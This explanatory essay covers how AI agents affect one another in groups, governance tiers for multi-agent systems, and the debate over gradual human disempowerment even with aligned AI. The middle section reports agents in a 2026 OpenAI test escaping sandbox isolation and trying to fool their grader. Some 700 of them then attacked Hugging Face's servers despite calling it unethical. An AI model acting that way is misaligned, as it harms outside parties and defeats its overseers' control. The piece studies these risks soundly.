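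The gap between single agents and groups doesn't appear with every model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in groups. With GPT-5-mini, single agents were more effective because the model had trouble with basics such as email formatting. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model behaves well alone but not in a group, and the evidence supports that.

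The agents in each group shared one goal, so the experiment doesn't show how agents representing different people would bargain. It is relevant to spillovers, because a discriminatory loan plan or a feed of false news mostly harms people other than the client. A group that scores higher on business and lower on ethics has served the client's stated goal better while doing more harm to others. Instructing the agents to obey the client wouldn't prevent that harm.

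### Agents that were meant to be isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks. Each worked in its own sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it from contacting the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 of the agents nevertheless used a shared message board that nobody had approved, and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

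OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents on the board looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and most of the attack seems to have been aimed at learning how that program worked. The same program scored all of them, so whatever one agent discovered was useful to the rest.

Isolating agents can limit how far a discovery spreads. Suppose 1,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering some trick. If they are isolated, on average one agent ends up with it. If they share a message board, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one agent discovers the trick, and then all 1,000 have it, so the average rises to 632. No single agent has become more capable, and testing one agent at a time would still show a 1 in 1,000 chance.

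The real agents also divided the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

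During the main phase of the attack, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave more weight to the usefulness of the research and to helping their peers. At least one agent decided not to take part.

The 1,200 agents were a small, unrepresentative part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Most found the board because they were already trying to cheat, so the chance that an ordinary agent would join such an attack must be much lower than 90 per cent. The agents were also disobedient, so the incident isn't an example of loyal delegates harming people through interaction alone.

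The test was designed on the assumption that the agents were independent. The incident showed that their separate sandboxes relied on some of the same internal infrastructure, which was enough to connect them. Obedient agents could be connected in the same way if they share a supplier, database or message service, even when their principals believe the agents work separately.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note. A reader of the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the terms of access were still far too restrictive, and called for independence like that of transport accident investigators. OpenAI also published its own report, which the three investigators did not see in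 advance or check.

### Many messages and little influence

The best evidence that AI agents can mix without affecting one another comes from Moltbook, a public forum where they post and reply to each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls Moltbook the largest lasting society of AI agents open to the public. The study looked for changes in the agents like those that living together produces in people, such as shared language, adjustment to feedback and leaders with lasting influence.

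A study of the message board Moltbook found that its AI agents influenced one another very little. The overall mix of topics and language settled quickly, but the agents remained distinct. Each agent's posts changed only slightly over time. Reactions from other agents didn't affect what an agent wrote next, and agents that replied to each other didn't become more alike. The number of messages was therefore a poor guide to how much the agents influenced one another.

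Denser interaction does not always raise the coupling. In the market-stall model each new link added the same amount to *b*, but a link on Moltbook seems to have added almost nothing. OpenAI's test probably came out differently because its agents had a common problem and could use each other's discoveries, while an agent on Moltbook had little to gain from reading the next post.

But the result applies to what agents write, and agents can affect one another's outcomes without changing their style. The trading programs in the 2010 crash, for example, followed the same rules throughout. It is also hard to tell from a post whether an agent wrote it unprompted or on its owner's instructions. An agent that repeats what its owner tells it to say would look stable whatever the other agents did, so some of the stability may come from the owners.

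Average influence can also be low while a few messages have a large effect. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on an internal platform where over 100 agents, each tied to a human principal, share forums, direct messages, a marketplace and a reputation system. The attacks were meant to find failures that occur only when agents interact. The post also cites earlier experiments in which a harmful instruction spread by itself from one cooperating agent to the next.

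### Similar behaviour from shared models

Agents can also act alike without exchanging messages, and even a small correlation between delegates weakens each principal's control over her own outcome. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out that existing models of mixed human and AI populations typically assume that the artificial agents are independent, but that agents owned by the same company might behave in a coordinated way.

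The experiments on groups give a rough measure of how often copies of one model make the same choice. Shen and colleagues gave the news task to a single Opus 4.1 agent 50 times, and in 30 of those runs it built the same kind of system, a language model combined with fixed safeguards. In the sepsis task, 24 of 50 runs used the same simple way of prompting a model. The agents had no contact with each other, and about half of them made the same choice because they were copies of one model with the same instructions.

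Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested preferred the first offer, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. Customers who choose different AI companies would therefore still have agents that share this habit.

Agents' tendency to take the first offer would matter once tables were scarce. Suppose that 90 customers each get offers from the same three equally good restaurants, that each restaurant has 30 tables, and that one always answers first and another always last. If customers chose at random, they would spread out fairly evenly, and only about 5 would find their restaurant full. In one of the tests, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. At those rates, about 54 customers would go to the fastest restaurant and 12 to the slowest, so about 24 would find no table. If every agent took the first offer, 60 customers would find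 no table. Each agent's choice would still be reasonable for its own customer, because the restaurants are equally good.

Similar concentration appeared in another simulated market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with people in a market where experts sell services to customers who know less than they do. Nearly all the agents took part, compared with 50 to 60 per cent of human sellers in the original experiment, but the agents' trade was much more concentrated on a few sellers.

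Project Deal gives some reason to doubt that different instructions from different principals always make their agents less alike. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard and others asked for kindness, but Anthropic found no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices, once it accounted for the higher asking prices of the aggressive sellers. The agents did respond to their instructions, and one that was asked to talk like a luckless cowboy did so in every message. The choice of model did have a measurable effect on prices.

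With 69 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Anthropic itself cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed. Nobody has yet measured the correlation between delegates that act for different people in a real market, which the market-stall model requires.

### Who can keep agents apart

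If interaction between agents causes harm, the remedy depends on who has authority over all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | OpenAI's test in July 2026 |
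| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on shared rules | A marketplace that sets terms for members |
| Open environments | No central authority | Agents that meet on the public internet |

(The examples are not from their report.) An organisation's own controls reach every agent in the first tier, fewer in the second and very few in the third. The incident at OpenAI is discouraging because it began in the first tier, where isolation should be easiest.

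A marketplace in the second tier can change how agents affect one another by changing what they see. *Magentic Marketplace* suggests that the timing of offers matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that what pricing agents can see of their rivals affects prices and, in a market for identical goods, determines how customers and sellers divide the gains from trade. Reid and colleagues don't analyse dealings between two consumers' agents directly, although Project Deal consisted entirely of such dealings. If the two consumers don't share a platform, nobody can set rules for what their agents see.

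In the third tier, one remaining protection is that an agent can leave. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies when the threat of leaving is enough. In its game, agents can join a group whose members split a fixed cost, but the leader can take money from a member for private gain. The member may notice and leave, and the leader then has one fewer member to share the cost with.

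Suppose the cost is 60 per round, split equally. In a group of three, each pays 20, and if one member leaves, the leader's share rises by 10. In a group of ten, each pays 6, and the leader's share rises by only 0.67. In general, losing one member of a group of size *m* costs the leader 60/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round. Suppose also that the leader can take 1 from a member, that the member then leaves half the time, and that the game has a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The expected number of future rounds is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which totals 9, so the leader's expected loss is 0.5 × 9 × 60/(*m*(*m* − 1)), or 270/(*m*(*m* − 1)). This exceeds the gain of 1 only in groups of 16 or fewer. A single leader of 30 agents would therefore gain by taking from a member, but the leaders of two groups of 15 would not.

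The limit would change if someone replaced the member who left or if members left together. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran ten simulations with 30 AI agents each. Several groups formed repeatedly but didn't last. Agents moved to larger groups to save money, leaders took from them, members left, and new groups formed.

A member's result also depended on which model led the group. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna were about equally willing to lead, but in identical situations Sol took from members more often. Each agent in the game was supposed to pursue its own interest, so this wasn't disobedience. A person whose delegate joins such a group gets a lower cost, but the leader works for somebody else, and neither she nor her delegate controls which model the leader runs on.

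## Whether aligned AI for every person would keep humanity in control

In the cost-sharing game, a loyal delegate couldn't stop another person's agent from taking money from the delegate's owner. Some researchers fear that a society of loyal delegates could fail people in a similar way. In January 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued that humans could slowly lose influence without an AI revolt, which they called gradual disempowerment. They concluded that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent this.

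Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people so far because none of them could thrive without people's participation. A government funded by taxes on wages needs its workers, but it would have little incentive to give citizens a say if its revenue came from AI companies instead. Competition pushes every organisation to replace people wherever AI does the job better, because those that refuse lose ground. The changes also reinforce one another. A company that has replaced its staff can spend the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect the jobs that remain. People could lose control permanently. They could even go extinct, because they need a lot of resources to live well and these systems might stop providing them.

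The co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued again in an interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. He put the probability of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent by 2100.

### The argument that loyal AI is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, objected in the comments under the paper. He doubted that people would lose power in this way if each AI really did what its principal wanted and making it do so cost little extra. His argument comes down to three steps:

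1. Each person has an AI that serves them.
2. Each AI protects that person's share of power.
3. So people together keep control.

A person's outcome depends on their share of the world's resources and on how much those resources are worth in total. A good AI can defend that person's share, but the total worth depends on what everyone does.

Greenblatt expects that, soon after very powerful AI arrives, industry could grow until its waste heat boiled the oceans, and that anyone who stayed out of the boom might fall far behind. Suppose ten groups each own a tenth of all industry. If nine of them double their factories and the tenth refuses, its share drops from 10 to about 5 per cent. If all ten double, each still has 10 per cent, but industry produces twice as much heat. A loyal AI would therefore advise each group to double, even though none of them would then control the temperature.

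The third step would follow if the heat stayed on the land of whoever produced it, because the outcomes would then be separable and each group could choose its own climate. It would also follow if the groups could agree on a limit and enforce it. If neither condition holds, the third step can be false even when the first two are true.

Greenblatt expects coordination to work in this case. He doubts that people would still have failed to agree by the time the oceans were boiling, and he thinks that protecting people in the meantime would take fairly few resources. His claim is also weaker than the third step suggests. He argues that some people will still hold most of the power, but accepts that they may hold it very unequally and may have destroyed most of the planet's natural life.

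The second step also has a weakness, because a person may not let an AI protect them. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, wrote of a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI built to satisfy foolish wishes won't make them wise. He pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. In reply to a similar point, Greenblatt said that people with power will at least ask whether they are about to lose it. That seems right for a prime minister or a large shareholder. Someone who ignores good advice would lose influence to people who take it, so this weakness mostly moves power from some people to others.

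### Copying a rival's strategy

Greenblatt's confidence in the second step rests on an idea that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. The name comes from a game theory argument about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both would then be sure to win, which is impossible.

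Christiano applied this loosely to competition over the future. Suppose people with loyal AIs own 99 per cent of the world's resources, and an AI that serves nobody owns the other 1 per cent. People can copy whatever that AI does to increase its share, using each of their own 99 parts, so they should expect to keep about 99 per cent. This requires the resources to be flexible, like money or computers, so that their owners can decide later what to use them for.

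Under the assumption, people keep their shares, but the total value can still fall. When Ada and Ben copy each other perfectly and both run their pumps at 50, each has half the water, as they would at 10, but each gains 50 instead of 90.

Christiano himself listed many ways in which copying could fail. Several of them come from the effects that one party has on another, and some don't:

| What goes wrong | Why copying fails | A failure of separability? |
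|---|---|---|
| Alignment doesn't work | People's AIs serve them badly | No |
| People live for the present | They spend what a rival would invest | No |
| Threats | A rival that doesn't mind a ruined world can threaten to ruin it | Yes |
| Fragile bodies | A rival can poison air or food that only people need | Yes |
| Recklessness | One party takes risks that fall on everyone | Yes |
| Persuasion | A rival changes what people want | Yes |

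Threats show most clearly why separability matters. The AI with 1 per cent might threaten to release a deadly virus unless people give it more. People can't copy this strategy, because the virus would kill them and not the AI. If what each party did with its resources affected only itself, nobody could make such a threat. Greenblatt answers that he is optimistic people could protect themselves against biological weapons within a year or two of having vastly superhuman AI, though he admits that the transition could be dangerous.

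People who spend their money on themselves reduce their influence over the future. Christiano calculated that if the rival AI invests all of its 1 per cent and people invest only a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI ends up with close to 10 per cent of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss, because people can then compete on equal terms with the money they set aside. But this holds only if they never draw on that money, since someone who takes out a little more every year also loses a little of their share every year.

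### Two teams, one of which keeps its people in charge

A defender of the thesis answered Greenblatt with an example. Two teams of people and AIs compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The bold team's people tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The careful team's people give the same instruction, but only on the condition that they are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that the bold team would survive but its people would no longer be in power, which can happen without either AI disobeying.

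Greenblatt disagreed with the example. He saw no reason why only one team should survive, and he thought the careful team should instead ask for as much power as possible for its people. If their AI is loyal, it can compete exactly as the bold team's does while deferring to the people on what to do with the results. It needs to set aside only a tiny fraction of those results to keep the people alive. He thought people could hand over the decisions without losing power, as long as they still decided how to spend the profits.

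He also worked through the case in which nobody has solved alignment yet. Suppose the careful team is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and that the leader takes everything. Without pausing, the careful team wins half the time. If it stops for a month to work on alignment, it wins only if it was more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. If the work succeeds half the time, the team's people end up in control one time in six, down from one in two. This is a large loss, but the team takes it only once, because afterwards it has either a loyal AI or one that helps make its successors loyal.

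Greenblatt concluded that his opponent expected to pay for caution forever, while he expected to pay once. The following figures are an illustration. They give the careful team's size as a percentage of its rival's, if the two are otherwise equal:

| Cost of caution | After 1 week | After 13 weeks | After a year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% once | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5% at first, then a tenth less each week | 95% | 68% | 60% | 60% |
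| 5% every week | 95% | 51% | 7% | 0.5% |

The defender gave two reasons to expect that keeping humans in control would remain a competitive disadvantage. First, when AIs can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its people to make an informed decision will not survive. Second, relying on AIs without strong evidence that they are loyal is irresponsible, even if they are, and good evidence may remain hard to get. People who skip the checks and hope for the best would then keep pulling ahead.

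The burden of checking is the stronger reason. A team can drop slow meetings once it trusts its AI, which is Greenblatt's point about handing over decisions. But it has to check each new model before trusting it, because the new model may be different. If each model can help check the next, the burden falls over time, as in the middle row of the table, and the careful team ends up smaller but still able to compete. Neither side offered a measurement that would show which row is most accurate.

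If the bold team grows by 10 per cent a week, the careful team still grows by 4.5 per cent, even if caution slows it every week. After a year it is about ten times its original size, though only 7 per cent as large as the bold team. With tanks of their own, its people would be richer and as free as before. They would be in trouble only if the bold team could outbid them for land and electricity, take their customers or attack them. The example therefore supports the thesis only if the teams' outcomes are coupled, as those of most real competitors are.

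Another commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on labour. One spends half on a person and half on five AI workers, while the other employs ten AI workers. The commenter argued that an investor would prefer the second company. Greenblatt agreed that everyone might soon be out of work, but denied that this would end human control. Feeding everyone costs around 1 per cent of the world's income, and a small group of people with loyal AIs could easily afford to support everyone else. The commenter concluded that most people would lose control while a few kept it, and Greenblatt did not think the typical person should find this reassuring.

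### Waste, transfer and loss

The two sides often talk past each other because "losing control" can mean three things. At Ada and Ben's well, with the same costs as before, the gains look like this:

| | Ada | Ben | A pump that no person controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 90 | 90 | – |
| Waste | 50 | 50 | – |
| Transfer among people | 40 | 120 | – |
| Loss by people in general | 30 | 30 | 90 |

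Waste occurs when Ada and Ben both run their pumps at 50, which makes the total smaller but leaves the shares equal. In the transfer, Ben runs at 30 and Ada stays at 10, so he gains at her expense. In the last row, both hold back but a third pump runs at 30. People as a group then have less than half of the gains, and no redistribution between Ada and Ben would recover the rest.

Greenblatt stressed that if people in general lose part of their share of power, something that isn't a person has to gain it. Corruption and failures to cooperate waste resources and move power from some people to others, but he saw no reason why they would, on balance, move it out of human hands. He granted that, in principle, the spillovers when everyone seeks power without coordinating could be so bad that each person is left with almost nothing and some non-human entity ends up in control, even if alignment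 works. But he found no plausible case for this in the paper.

If every AI does what its principal wants, the third pump could belong to an AI that owns property or to an organisation, but not to a rebellious AI. One commenter argued that society is unlikely to give AIs property rights before it can trust them, and a co-author of the paper replied that he expected this safeguard to fail first. Companies and states can also be principals, and an AI that faithfully serves a company may not serve anyone in it. Kulveit takes this view, assuming that institutions' AIs will serve the institutions. He thinks presidents and chief executives are often servants of the organisations they nominally run.

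### Davidson's objections and the authors' answers

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most detailed criticism. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the thesis either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He can imagine everyone losing power even if alignment works, but guesses this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

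He argues that people will own the capital even when nobody pays for their labour. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to what it costs to run them, because it is so easy to make more AI workers, and governments can tax anything above that.

Kulveit replied that this makes people depend more on the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson objected that savings already depend completely on the state. A reply on Kulveit's behalf made what seems the better argument, that someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. Wage earners provide something others need, but shareholders depend on others being willing to honour their shares.

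Davidson also suggests that governments could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. This would give everyone a steady income, but it wouldn't preserve their share of total wealth. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and other owners reinvest everything, a person who spends all the interest has half their original share after about seven years and a tenth after about 25. Their income buys the same amount of food unless food prices rise, which could happen if richer buyers want the farmland. Another participant in the debate imagined monkeys who own index funds but still have to sell their forest, because governments and companies keep raising bids and taxes on the land.

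The two also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to decide what sells and others to copy the people who flourish because of their choices. Kulveit answered that culture largely creates the preferences people spend their money on. He pointed out that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money influence what the richest man in the world thinks. This is a good objection to the idea that wealth protects people's minds. But in his example, people are still influencing other people, and Davidson added that people will own the AIs that produce culture.

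Davidson asks how the heads of the American and Chinese governments and the main AI companies could lose power without noticing. There are only dozens of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they could have truthful AI advisers. Kulveit offered the British customs service as a counterexample. It has collected money in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. At first the king had a large say in it and could spend the proceeds, but he no longer can. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose power smoothly, since Charles I was beheaded for resisting Parliament and others gave way for fear of the same. Another problem with the example is that the power kings lost went to Parliament and its voters, so it stayed with people.

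Kulveit's best argument is a dilemma about government AIs. If they serve the state as an institution, officials will approve whatever the AIs propose. If they serve one person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which the rest of the state and the citizens would resist. Davidson asked why an AI that serves the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people, and why officials wouldn't notice a problem and change the AI's instructions.

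Part of the answer is that in a government with checks and balances, no official can change the AI's instructions alone. Each official's control over the AI is deliberately non-separable, because it depends on the others agreeing. Officials could still change the instructions together, so the dilemma is whether they would agree in time, which is a problem parliaments have always had.

A co-author also argued that leaders may accept bad bargains. Someone might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over their domain, and each person who does this puts pressure on the rest to do the same. Davidson replied that this sounds like misalignment, since a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented their interests. The co-author denied this, but said they worried more that safe AI would perform much worse, so that competition would stop people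 from using it even if it existed. This concession brings the argument back to the careful team's weekly 5 per cent, and supports Davidson's claim that the convincing scenarios involve AIs that aren't aligned in practice.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the thesis, assuming that researchers have solved alignment. In his story, AI companies could offer truthful AI but don't, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. The companies come to believe their own claims, so even their owners hear no warnings. A minority still wants the truth, but it can't fix this by copying others' strategies because it holds less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth. It could perhaps keep that share, but it would get nothing if society decided how to use the universe by a vote.

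The vote is a good example of a non-separable outcome, because a minority cannot win by copying the majority's strategy. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, though he still gives it little weight. He argues that companies need AI to be truthful wherever people can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere, and that their staff would have strong reasons to keep truthful models for themselves. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That is reasonable if people keep the means to respond while the problem develops, which Kulveit and his co-authors doubt.

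### Cheap bargaining between agents

Much of this trouble starts with spillovers that nobody pays for, and AI agents may make it easier to pay. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, the people affected by a spillover will reach a deal that leaves no further gains from bargaining. But bargaining usually has a cost. Ada and Ben would each gain 40 by agreeing to run their pumps at 10 instead of 50, so an agreement is worth making if it costs each of them 5 in time and trouble, but not if it costs 50. A hundred gardeners form 4,950 pairs, too many for each pair to meet and bargain.

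Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that AI agents could do this bargaining on a vast scale. A person's agent would know what avoiding noise, smoke or a blocked view was worth to that person, and would negotiate with the agents of whoever caused it. The economist Peyman Shahidi and his co-authors also argued that year that agents could greatly reduce the cost of finding partners, comparing terms and making contracts, so markets could exist where they are now too expensive to run. The parties would price the spillover themselves, without the authority that taxes need or the single owner that mergers need.

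A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's review *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* proposed a system that people and AIs could choose to join. It would give more resources to those who cooperated, so that its members would outperform everyone else. In the example of the two teams, the careful team would then have a weekly gain instead of a weekly loss.

Duvenaud agrees with Greenblatt that agents loyal to one person or organisation will at some point start working on the problem for their principals, but he asks whether collective action becomes easier or harder when everyone gets smarter at the same time. A better negotiator is also better at bluffing and at finding ways around a contract. If 99 gardeners agree to pump slowly, the hundredth does best by staying out and pumping fast, and every gardener's agent can work this out.

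Agents also have to know that the other side will keep its promise. Davidson describes how two countries' AIs might fail at this. The first country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of the second country's AI before trusting it. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets, and it could rule that out only by inspecting that AI in turn. A co-author of the paper said another obstacle is that there is often no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. Bargains can also harm people who aren't part of them, as when sellers collude at their customers' expense.

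Even perfect bargaining removes only waste. It doesn't determine who owned what at the start, and a person who owns nothing that others want has nothing to bargain with. Suppose Ben owns the well outright. He can run his pump at 20, take all 200 litres by the end of the day and gain 180, as much as he and Ada would gain together by holding back. No deal with Ada could increase the total, so his agent has no reason to offer her one. The result is equally efficient if the owner is a company whose AI faithfully serves the company and no person in particular. In that case, neither Ada nor Ben gets any water.
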